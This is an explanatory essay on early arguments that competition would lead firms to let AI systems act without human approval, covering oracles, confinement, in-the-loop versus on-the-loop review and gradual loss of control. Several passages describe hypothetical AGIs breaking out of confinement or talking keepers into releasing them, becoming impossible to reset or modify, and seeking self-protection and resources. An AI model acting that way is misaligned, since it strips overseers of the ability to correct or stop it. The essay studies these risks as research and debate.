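# Early arguments that market competition would push firms to give AI systems autonomy

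## What it means for a firm to give an AI system autonomy

During the 2010s, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence predicted that companies would let AI systems act without first asking a person. They reasoned that approval takes time and money, so a company that insists on it may lose business to a rival that does not. The fullest early statement of this argument is in a survey article, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), first released as a technical report in 2013. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They reviewed what researchers had proposed to do about the dangers of very advanced AI, and also argued that the owners of such systems would be tempted to give them autonomy.

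Whether the prediction is right depends a good deal on what "giving a system autonomy" means, and the early writers did not always distinguish between the possible meanings.

### Narrow AI, AGI and oracle AI

Writers on AI risk around 2013 distinguished narrow AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI does well in one domain, such as chess or arithmetic. AGI, which nobody had built, would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the terms this way, though they admit that the real difference may not be so clear. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) more abstractly equates general intelligence with efficient optimization across domains, which is roughly the capacity to reach goals in many different settings without wasting resources.

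Engineers often have to heavily modify or redesign a narrow AI system before it can do a new job. An AGI could learn the job, which would make it much cheaper to replace people with machines. But Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016, expected the competitive pressure to appear while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general.

An oracle AI is a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling such a system in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An oracle might recommend a treatment to a doctor, but it would not write the prescription. It affects the world through a person, who decides what to do with its answer.

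### Permission to act

In the economic argument, autonomy means permission for an AI system to act without a person approving each action. It is separate from capability, which is how well the system does the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treating autonomy as a choice developers make when they design an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to take actions. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has much less autonomy than a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching.

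An online lender might use an AI system to judge applications for small personal loans. The system looks at an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and works out whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. It can do nothing else, but the company can run it in very different ways without changing its accuracy.

Suppose first that the company wants a loan officer to approve every loan. The system proposes a decision, and the officer accepts it, changes the amount or rejects it before any money is paid out. This is human review, in which a person checks what the system proposes before it takes effect. The officer is said to be *in the loop*. The system works much like an oracle, since it only gives advice for a person to act on.

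The company might instead settle for supervision. The system then accepts an applicant and pays out the money at once, while the officer, who is now *on the loop*, follows its decisions on a screen and can overrule one or halt all payments. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly the officer notices a mistake and whether anyone can still undo it. The officer can reopen the case of an honest applicant who was wrongly refused the next morning, but if the system lends to a fraudster, the money has probably gone by then.

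Finally, the company might let the system make loans with nobody approving or watching them. The managers then find out how the system is doing from repayment figures that arrive months later. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI applications, calls this arrangement *human-out-of-the-loop*. The managers still own the system and can switch it off.

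Many firms will want something in between. Engineers have drawn up graded scales of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues define five levels, including one at which the agent asks for approval only in risky situations specified in advance. A lender using that level would let the system decide small loans alone and have it send large ones to an officer.

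The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" entered the literature on AI risk largely through discussions of robotic weapons, but programmers now face the same choice every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's AI tool for writing and running software. At the time of the study, the tool asked for approval before each action unless the user told it otherwise. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the tool more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the tool does between a user's instruction and its next stop.

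Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the tool, from being in the loop to being on the loop. Newcomers approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but the figures come only from Anthropic's data on its own product. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than average from the start, in which case experience explains less of the change.

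The same study gives some support for separating permission from capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, but if capability alone drove it, one would expect a jump with each release of a better model. Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January. Still, Anthropic concludes that users give its models less latitude than the models could handle.

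Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" an agent consults may be another AI, so an agent that must ask a second program for permission counts as less than fully autonomous, even if no person reviews its actions. This difference between autonomy and the absence of human review will matter more as AI systems begin to check one another. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company has replaced a person's approval of each action with an automated check as the standard setting for many customers, though engineers at some of them still read the finished code before accepting it. These firms have given up human review of individual steps but kept it for the result. Whether a system has autonomy therefore depends on what counts as an action, and for the lender the natural unit is the individual loan.

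### Tasks, permission and the ability to stop

A firm can give an AI system permission to act and more tasks to do. The firm can also lose the practical ability to stop or replace the system, often without anyone deciding to give it up.

Tasks are the most visible of these. The lender might begin with credit decisions and later have the system look for forged documents, write to customers and chase late payments. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the usual reasons for such steps: machines can be cheaper than salaried staff, faster, and less prone to error. But even if the system takes on more tasks, a person could still have to approve every letter and loan.

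Whether a company can still stop the system is harder to tell, because the company always keeps the legal right to switch off its own software. Suppose the lender has dismissed the officers who knew how to judge an application by hand, and promises customers an answer within a minute. Switching the system off would then close the business for weeks. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe this process across a whole society, in which AGIs do more and more of the work and become "ever more difficult to replace". They add that an AGI could hold power inside a corporation either as its chief executive or by carrying out the countless small tasks on which the company's daily business depends.

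A firm can therefore keep one kind of control and lose another. A lender whose officers sign every loan may be unable to process applications without the system, and their signatures may be a weak check if they lack the time or confidence to disagree with its recommendations. Another lender might give the system full permission to decide loans alone, but keep a few trained officers and the old scoring rules in reserve so that it could withdraw the system in an afternoon.

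Replacing workers and removing human review are also separate decisions, because a firm can do either without the other. The lender could dismiss nearly all the staff who prepare files and keep a handful who approve loans. It could also stop having officers approve loans and move them to customer complaints, dismissing nobody. Replacing workers saves their wages, while removing review avoids the cost and delay of checking.

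Early writers often moved from AI taking over a task to AI acting without human approval, and didn't comment on the change. Sotala and Yampolskiy open the sketch of their argument with the automation of jobs, and within a few sentences they are discussing autonomous AGIs that make a growing share of decisions. (They give separate reasons for removing people from decisions much later, when they discuss oracles.) One of their examples, a vending machine that replaces a shop attendant, suggests why the two ideas are easy to merge. Nobody approves each sale, because paying a person to do so would cost as much as the attendant did. For very simple work, taking over the task and acting without approval are practically the same thing. But checking a well-prepared loan file may take far less effort than preparing it, so a lender that automates the preparation has a real choice about whether to keep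 a person approving the loans.

Sotala went further in 2016. He treated putting an AI in charge of a business and replacing all its employees with an AI as two degrees of the same development, and he wrote that automation "inherently involves giving the AI systems whatever agency they need" to run the company better. His claim depends heavily on the word "inherently". In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economists' account of AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish agents that advise a person from agents that carry out a transaction on the person's behalf. They predict that as agents take over tasks, human effort will instead shift toward judgment, oversight and dealing with other people. On that view, automation can leave people doing more reviewing than before. This too is a forecast, but it shows that someone can accept everything the early writers said about jobs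 and still reject their conclusion about review.

### Plans that relied on the owners

People in the 2010s cared whether companies would let AI systems act without a person's approval mainly because several plans for making advanced AI safe consisted of keeping it subordinate. Under one plan, builders would make only oracles, which answer questions and leave all actions to people. Under another, called confinement or "boxing", they would shut an AGI into an isolated computing environment and control what went in and out. *oracle ai*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, notes a long debate over whether such systems are safer than free ones. Much of that debate concerned whether a system far more intelligent than its keepers could break out or talk them into releasing it.

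Sotala pointed out that confining an AI assumes its builders want to keep it confined. One careful group's success may matter little once another group builds a similar system and frees it on purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already argued that preventing a catastrophe requires nearly all AGIs to be either safe or unable to do much harm. They also thought that a free-acting AGI would serve its creators better than a restricted one, which gives each owner a motive to lift the restrictions.

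Even if each company is likely to keep its oracle as an oracle, it may be unlikely that all of them will. Suppose that twenty companies each own an oracle, and that each has a 95% chance of keeping it as one. If their choices are independent, the chance that all twenty do so is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, and the choices probably wouldn't be independent. A regulation that bound every company would make them all more likely to hold back, while one company's release of an autonomous system might make the others more likely to follow. The chance that all twenty hold back therefore depends on what connects their decisions, and early writers considered competition the most important connection.

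Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that the first team to build a purely calculating oracle might get around the problem by using it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI. The plan would then depend on a single owner. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported this suggestion and counted both oracles and confinement among the more promising proposals for the medium term. They did not regard oracles as a solution in themselves, because an owner could turn one into a free-acting system with relatively little trouble. The lender could do the same. Its system already works out which loans to make, so the company could let it pay out the money just by no longer asking the loan officer.

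## The argument in the 2013–2015 survey

It may be easy for a company to turn an oracle it owns into a free-acting system, but the company would also need a motive. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that many owners would have one, and they explained why in different parts of a long survey of other people's ideas.

### How the survey came about

The survey began as a draft by Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. They posted it for a week of public comment as *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* and hoped to publish it in a sequel to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It was meant to bring together all the major proposals for dealing with AGI, with comments roughly from the viewpoint of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. The three warned readers that it did not aim to be strongly argumentative.

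MIRI published the finished report itself in 2013 because it was too long for a journal. Sotala, who did most of the writing, said it had 82 pages and over 250 references, and called it the first comprehensive survey of what people had said about the risks of AGI. The journal *Physica Scripta* nevertheless accepted a version in November 2014 and published it online that December, in a volume dated 2015. Muehlhauser is no longer listed as an author of that version but appears in the acknowledgements. Sotala and Yampolskiy later reworked the material into two chapters of a 2017 book on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines far surpass human intelligence.

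Despite the 2015 date, the survey's argument predates Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which soon became the best-known book on the subject. According to a footnote in the journal version, the book came out after the authors had written their text, too late for them to take it properly into account.

Sotala and Yampolskiy spend most of the survey describing and evaluating what others had proposed, such as review boards for AGI research, bans, boxing, oracles, and methods for teaching machines human values. They use the economic argument mainly as a reason to doubt some of these proposals. They never defend it fully as a thesis of their own, but its parts can be put together and assessed.

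### Putting the argument together

The longest part of the argument is the case for automating jobs to cut costs and improve efficiency and quality. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention programs that replace lawyers and legal aides by finding relevant legal documents, and virtual assistants that replace customer service staff. They also cite a report by the chief scientist of the US Air Force, who thought that needing fewer people offered the greatest potential for cutting costs. Sometimes machines take over only the difficult part of a profession, and less skilled employees can then do the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that with AGI it would eventually make economic sense to automate all or nearly all jobs.

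Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that firms can save on wages by having machines do the work, and they give a fair amount of evidence for this. They do not apply the argument to the people who check the work, though it would be easy to extend. A loan officer who reviews files also draws a salary, which a lender could save. Their argument for removing people from decisions is based on speed instead. It covers fewer firms than an argument from wages, which would apply to every firm that pays reviewers, even in a slow business.

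A second part of the argument appears in the survey's discussion of external constraints, which are restrictions imposed on an AGI from outside, such as boxing. The survey concludes that because a free-acting AGI would serve its creators better, not everyone will adopt such constraints.

The most important piece is a short passage headed "Oracles are likely to be released". Here the authors generalise from a few examples to any broad domain that involves "high stakes, adversarial decision making and a need to act rapidly". They expect autonomous systems increasingly to dominate such domains. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

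1. Some domains combine high stakes, adversaries and a need to act quickly.
2. In these domains, an owner whose AI system acts at once does better than an owner whose system waits for a person's approval.
3. Some owners will therefore give their systems autonomy.
4. Their opponents will then have to do the same or lose.
5. Neither rules nor the fear of accidents will hold back enough of them.
6. Corporate management and fraud detection are domains of this kind.

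If all six steps are true, autonomous systems will manage companies and catch fraudsters, even if the owners would have preferred to keep a person in charge. The survey presents this conclusion as likely rather than certain, and hedges several of the steps with "might" or "plausibly".

### What the authors show and what they assume

The survey's best evidence concerns speed. Trading algorithms trade within fractions of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve each trade. The survey adds that even long-term investors gain from being faster than their competitors. It also reports that the US military wanted to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and that the operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

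These cases show that in some domains, waiting for a person to decide can lead to large losses. But they are extreme, and few businesses lose much if a decision takes a minute.

The more general claim, that an AGI is worth more to its owner when it can act freely, has much weaker support. The survey states it without a source or an example in its discussion of constraints, and refers the reader to the section on oracles. That section makes a different claim, that a released oracle would be far more effective at furthering its own goals. The owner benefits only if those goals are close enough to the owner's, and the survey argues at length elsewhere that giving an AGI the right goals is very hard. An owner who accepted this would have a strong reason not to release the oracle.

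The argument can still hold despite this difficulty if owners underestimate the danger or fear something worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy take an example of the second case from the economist James Miller. A person close to death might rationally release a dangerous AGI, because even a small chance of being saved is better than certain death. A company a month from bankruptcy is in a somewhat similar position, since its owners have little left to lose.

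For most companies, the pressure would come from rivals. The authors write that if one's opponents are using more and more autonomous systems, one "might have little choice" but to hand over more control as well. They give no example of a company that lost business because it kept a human reviewer. They do report another of Miller's points, that AGI developers will take more risks the more of them there are, because each will reason that somebody else would take the risk anyway. But that point is about companies that build AGI. A lender that buys its software faces a different choice, and how much business it loses by waiting for a loan officer depends on how much its customers care about a quick answer.

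The passage on oracles doesn't discuss whether rules could stop the trend, but the survey has a long section on regulating AGI research. There, Sotala and Yampolskiy note that legislation tends to lag behind technology and that interest groups lobby to shape it. They also report Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's view that speculative long-term risks are unlikely to lead governments to regulate AGI, because it is hard to define, has obvious economic benefits and could spread through many industries. But Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulation and point out that countries have successfully regulated many technologies together, so they seem only partly convinced that rules would fail.

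### Corporate management and fraud detection

The survey mentions corporate management and fraud detection together in one sentence, without citing a source. That sentence is mainly about how much general intelligence various domains will require, and it suggests that management, fraud detection and warfare could use as much as they can get. But a need for intelligence is not a reason to remove the reviewer, because a company can take advice from a highly intelligent oracle and still make its own decisions. The argument applies to these domains only if they also need speed.

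Fraud detection often does. Suppose someone applies to the online lender under a stolen name. A system that can block the payment itself will probably stop more thefts than one that has to queue each suspicious case for an officer. Elsewhere, the survey mentions that automatic systems already flag credit cards as possibly stolen when the spending pattern is unusual, though it gives this as an example of a nuisance to customers.

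But the lender's adversary is a thief, not another lender. Competition between lenders would push them toward autonomous fraud detection only if being worse than other lenders at stopping fraud put a lender at a disadvantage. Thieves might move on to whichever lender is slowest to react, or a lender with smaller losses might be able to offer cheaper loans. The survey makes neither argument, though both are plausible. The lender could also let its system block payments but not release them. A person would then decide, without having to rush, whether a blocked customer should get the money. This would give the lender most of the benefit of speed and keep a good deal of human review.

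Corporate management is a much more doubtful example. The stakes are high and there are plenty of rivals, but many of the most important decisions take weeks or months. If the lender is thinking of buying a competitor, giving the directors an extra day to read the system's recommendation would make almost no difference. Other management decisions, such as which interest rates to advertise that morning, are more like trading. The argument therefore works better for routine decisions than for the large ones people usually picture when they imagine an AI running a company.

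### Reviewers who no longer check

Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought that human review could fail even where firms keep it. People who are formally in the loop may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an oracle's answers.

One of the survey's examples is APACHE, an expert system that gave medical advice to doctors. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn had suggested that as doctors came to trust it, they might begin to act on its recommendations automatically. Challenging it would become increasingly hard, and the system might eventually, in effect, dictate clinical decisions. Another example is that modern bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter because nobody can then blame them for a mistake, and following an AGI's recommendations would protect them even better.

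The point about APACHE is a prediction. The survey does not report that doctors had stopped using their judgment. If the prediction is right, it strengthens the economic argument, because a reviewer who approves everything still costs money and takes time but catches no errors, so a firm loses nothing by dismissing that reviewer. It would also mean that counting the firms with a person in the loop overstates how much control people have.

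### What the survey calls a bottleneck

The journal version of the survey uses the word "bottleneck" in three places, but never to describe a human reviewer who limits the speed of a whole process. In the discussion of jobs, bottlenecks are tasks that need more flexibility than narrow AI has, and so hold up further automation. In the discussion of how AGI might be developed, they are the parts of the research that still require human effort, and the survey calculates how much faster the research could go as those parts shrink. The survey also says that the biological component would bottleneck people whose brains were partly computers.

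The difference matters to a firm. A researcher who holds up the development of AGI is doing work that no machine can do yet, so removing that bottleneck takes an invention. A loan officer who approves the system's decisions is checking work that a machine has already done, and the lender can remove that delay at any time by changing its rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy clearly mean the second kind of delay when they write about oracles and fast decisions, though they don't call it a bottleneck there.

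### From delegation to loss of control

Even if companies do let AI systems act alone, it takes a further argument to show that this is dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways, one sudden and one gradual, in which AGIs might come to threaten humanity. In the sudden one, AGIs rapidly become far more numerous or more intelligent, perhaps by improving their own software. A single project could be enough to start this, so the economic argument adds little here. The gradual one depends heavily on what companies do.

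In the gradual scenario, the AGIs become harder to replace as people rely on them more. As the AGIs act faster and more independently, people have fewer chances to step in before something goes wrong, and have to trust the AGIs to choose well. According to the survey, it might even be impossible to reset or modify an AGI that people had come to rely on. This could end badly even if the AGIs are not hostile but only indifferent to what people value, because nobody would be in a position to correct them.

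People might also lose any bargaining power they had. Sotala and Yampolskiy use an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark to challenge the hope that AGIs would always find it worthwhile to trade with people. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but after the internal combustion engine arrived, the work that many horses could do was worth less than their feed, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention the argument that, if many AGIs compete, the winners may be those least burdened by goals such as respecting human values.

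The step from relying on AGIs to being unable to replace them is weaker than it looks, because relying on a kind of machine is different from relying on a particular one. A lender that cannot work without credit software can still switch to another supplier's system. Being able to switch would help little if all the available systems shared the same fault, or if switching took so long that the damage came first. The authors do say that AGIs would be easy to copy, so that many might share one design, but they make this point when discussing the sudden route.

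### The objections of Whitby and Bales

The survey reports some opposing views, including those of Blay Whitby, who wrote about the social and ethical side of AI in the 1990s. Whitby thought that computers would augment people rather than replace them. He also pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority in the past, so there is no obvious reason to expect that intelligent machines would.

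Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that AGIs could become powerful without being more intelligent than people, because they could copy themselves, coordinate well, and think faster. An AGI that thought twice as fast as a person but was otherwise equal could beat that person at any intellectual task with a time limit. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not directly answer the historical point.

I think the survey's own examples can strengthen this reply, because owners give a trading program authority over trades for its speed, and it doesn't need to be intelligent.

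Whitby's prediction about augmentation is a more serious challenge. If AI systems mostly help people do their jobs, firms may well leave those people in charge. The survey accepts part of this, and cites Whitby in saying that machines can make professional work easier for less skilled employees. But augmentation does not rule out autonomy. The experienced Claude Code users described earlier still direct their own projects, yet many let the tool act without their approval at each step.

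In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales questions the inference from powerful AI to powerless people by distinguishing two meanings of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and if it is illegitimate, the other person is worse off by definition. Power to do things is different, because one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains this kind of power, and so do the patients. An increase in what AI systems can do therefore doesn't by itself imply that people will be able to do less.

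People could still lose power in two main ways. AI systems might seek control over people, either to use their labour or to keep them from interfering. Bales thinks this would probably require systems strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to suit the systems better than trade. Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that people need, which requires no such balance. In both cases, the worst outcomes are much more likely if the systems have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales.

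Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether humanity would be radically disempowered. One is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven AI systems. The economic argument, if it works, supports that claim but does not settle most of the others. Bales does not think all ten must be true. He does conclude that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the existing case for such empowerment speculative.

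Bales's objection has less force against a slow loss of control. He concentrates on AI systems that actively seize power, and sets aside the possibility that widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. He also leaves open whether many systems with modest goals could disempower people through their combined effects. Sotala and Yampolskiy's gradual story partly resembles both possibilities. But it also includes AGIs that stop being subservient while people can no longer replace them, and that part of the story needs some explanation of what the AGIs are trying to do.

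An AI system can be allowed to act on its own without having an open-ended goal. A lender's system, for example, could approve loans without human review and have no goal beyond judging each application. But the owners of a system that managed a whole company would probably have to give it an open-ended aim, such as increasing profits over many years. The economic argument would therefore most strongly support the fear of disempowerment in corporate management, but this is also where Sotala and Yampolskiy offer the least evidence that firms need to remove people from decisions.

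## Other versions of the argument, 2012 to 2018

Between 2012 and 2018, other writers also predicted that competition would push people out of decision-making, and some gave reasons missing from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. They agree more about the outcome than about its cause. Some point to speed, others point to the cost of employing people, and one argues that a system that can act will also become more intelligent. Because these reasons differ, one that persuades a trading firm may matter little to an online lender.

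### Speed and cheap copies

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, gave the plainest version of the argument from speed in his 2013 blog post *Autonomous systems are imminent*. The post draws on *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a paper he released as a preprint that year and published in a journal in July 2014.

Omohundro observed that most systems of the time behaved in ways their programmers had fixed in advance. Anything new required human involvement, so it could happen only at human speed. He argued that an owner can therefore gain a great deal from a system that makes its own decisions when there are rivals or time is short. His two commercial examples are high-frequency trading, in which milliseconds matter, and auction sniping, bidding in the last moments of an auction.

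Neither example quite fits the claim. Both show that owners want fast action, but people can often get that by approving a rule in advance. A buyer who uses a sniping program can choose the maximum bid the day before, and the program only has to place it at the right moment. Traders can also write and test many of their rules before the market opens. Omohundro's argument works better where events are too unpredictable for anyone to write the rule beforehand. He thought the pressure was strongest in the military, and gave missile defence and cyber warfare as examples. A company defending its network against hackers is in a somewhat similar position.

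His second reason is that an owner can copy an autonomous system cheaply and quickly, while every copy of a system that depends on people needs more people. He mentions a proposal for software agents that would run web businesses, such as renting out storage space. The agents would take payment in bitcoin and hire people online for jobs they couldn't do themselves.

Suppose, using invented figures, that such a business earns $20,000 a year before supervision, and that a supervisor costs $60,000. If each copy needs its own supervisor, nobody will run even one. Without supervisors, an owner could run a hundred copies and earn $2 million, at least until competition from other people's copies eliminated the profits. But if one person can supervise ten copies, supervision costs $6,000 per copy, leaving a profit of $14,000 each. A rival with no supervisors could still charge lower prices, but its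 advantage would be much smaller. The argument from copying therefore depends on how much supervision each copy needs.

Omohundro expected "automated business arms races" to speed up the development of autonomous systems, and very powerful ones to arrive within about a decade. He argued that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate, and will behave harmfully unless their designers take great care. He proposed starting with limited systems that designers can prove safe mathematically, then moving to more powerful ones in stages. He didn't propose resisting the competitive pressure by requiring human review, and a company could follow his plan and still give up that review entirely. The plan would therefore make autonomous systems safer without reducing their use.

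### Risks that somebody else would take

The economist James Miller wrote about companies that develop AGI in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012) and in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter on firms that might bring about a technological singularity. He is the source of the survey's point about developers who take a risk because somebody else would if they didn't. His reasoning is that one firm's caution achieves little, and it doesn't depend on speed.

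Suppose that a certain AGI design has a 10% chance of causing a global disaster, however many companies run it, and that each company thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of running it. If there are two companies, one of them can cut the risk from 10% to 5% by holding back. If there are ten, the chance that the other nine all hold back is only 1 in 512, so a company that holds back gives up its profit to cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

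This result assumes that the danger comes from a design the companies share. If each company's system had its own separate 10% chance of causing a disaster, a company with nine rivals could still cut the total risk by about 6 percentage points by holding back, so "somebody else would do it anyway" would be a much weaker excuse.

Robin Hanson, another economist, reviewed the book in *Miller's Singularity Rising*. He says one of Miller's own contributions is the argument that preventing the destruction of the world can be a public good that private firms undersupply. A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. A company that cancels a dangerous project bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it has too little reason to cancel even without rivals.

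Miller also thought self-interest could slow development. Investors would have little reason to fund AGI companies if they came to believe that an intelligence explosion was near and that people who didn't invest would gain or lose just as much from it. If Miller is right, these companies could run short of money just when their work becomes most dangerous.

Miller's whole analysis is about AGI that improves very suddenly. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he accepted that his chapter is worthless to anyone who considers such sudden improvement unlikely enough. He thought there was a significant chance that an AGI would go from human level to vastly smarter within days. Hanson considered this very unlikely, and compared it to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen on a private island out-invent the world's weapons makers. Miller reports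 the comparison fairly in his book, and agrees that an AI only a bit brighter than the mathematician John von Neumann would have no chance of outpacing all of humanity.

Hanson also complains that Miller discusses a single "ultra AI" and never an economy of many AIs. This limits how far Miller's argument applies to ordinary firms, since lenders or traders that compete through their AI systems form such an economy. A lender's manager has a reason for caution that Miller's AGI developers largely lack. She could say that a competitor will let its system approve loans alone if she doesn't, but her company would still bear most of the losses from its own bad loans.

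### Systems that act and systems that advise

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the most ambitious version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and revised since. He was responding to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, whose idea for using an oracle came up earlier.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best serve some goal, but a tool displays the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who is free to ignore it. If the calculation is a separate step in the program, the programmers can build either a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought that an AGI in tool mode would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

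Gwern replies that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, first because agents are worth more economically and then because they are more intelligent. One of his several economic reasons is that a person in the loop limits the speed of the whole process. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. As AI improves, a firm gives up more by keeping the person, and it might replace them with an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper.

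Another reason is that people make mistakes. Gwern's best evidence is the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to their programs but still helped by choosing among the suggested moves. By around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

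The chess example shows that a reviewer who once helped a system can start to make its results worse as the system improves. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so players can find out fairly quickly whether their choices help, while a lender needs months or years to learn whether its officers' corrections were right. Gwern also claims that human error now causes most airline accidents, and that it's unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer. This evidence is weaker because accident figures leave out the disasters that pilots prevented.

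Growth and customer demand are two further reasons to give AI systems autonomy. An organization that expands its use of AI quickly may be unable to hire enough people to watch it. Gwern says the US Air Force had this problem with drone pilots. Customers also want results more than advice. A driver would rather be at the destination than know the best route, and someone who applies for a loan wants the money. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

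Gwern supports the economic step with a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, so software that learns new tasks by itself would be a great advantage. This is a good reason to want general intelligence, but the passage doesn't address companies that lose business to less cautious rivals.

Gwern concludes that a world in which everyone uses tools is an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage and others then have to follow. He concedes that unusual situations, regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of simultaneous failures across many systems could slow or even stop the switch, but he thinks the pressure to switch would always remain.

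*Tools want to become agents*, an online post with a similar title, makes an argument that does not involve competition. Suppose an owner asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act, and a tool that does its job well would recommend this. The owner could still refuse, but would be rejecting the kind of advice they bought the tool to provide.

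### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

The second half of Gwern's argument begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. The set of things an agent can do, A, therefore contains the set of things a tool can do, T, and the best result in A must be at least as good as the best in T:

max(A) ≥ max(T)

The proof is valid but doesn't show much, because it compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern notes that a real agent needs enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. By the same reasoning as the proof, the worst result in A is at least as bad as the worst in T. An owner who can't tell in advance which kind of agent they will get might sensibly prefer the smaller set.

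Gwern's more substantial claim is that systems learn better when they can make choices. For example, a program might have to find a cut-off point on a scale from 0 to 1, where every example below the point is labelled "no" and every example above it "yes". If the examples arrive at random, the program needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose which examples to ask about, it can pick the middle of the remaining range each time, and ten are enough. Researchers call this active learning. For this toy problem, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), but the gains elsewhere are often smaller.

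Two other examples are AlphaGo and YouTube's recommendation system. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman level. YouTube had a system that predicted which video a user would watch next. It replaced this with one that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The new system could account for how a recommendation affects what the user does later. According to Gwern, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

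But none of these systems improved because a firm stopped requiring human approval. AlphaGo's moves affected nothing outside the game, and YouTube presumably had no employee approving each recommendation even before the change. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices a program makes about its own computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem. A lender could buy a credit system that learned by all these methods and still have an officer approve every loan.

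His argument does apply to learning that requires real actions. If the lender's officers reject every applicant with an irregular income, the system gets no data on which of them would have repaid. It would learn more if it could approve a few and record whether they repaid. But an officer could authorise a batch of such experiments in advance, so the firm would need to give up control only within limits it had set.

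One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. On this view, agents are useful, companies will build them, and people need not be involved in every decision. But most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, this training took perhaps 99.9% of the computation. A small amount of further training then turned the model into a useful chatbot. If most intelligence comes from prediction, being able to act adds little to it, and firms that use tools are at less of a disadvantage than Gwern supposed.

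The 99.9% figure is a rough estimate for a model from 2022, and developers have since moved more of their computation into reinforcement learning. Gwern also disputes the idea that prediction and agency are separate. He was struck by how well GPT-3, an earlier model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text, and he argues that imitation learning is itself a form of reinforcement learning.

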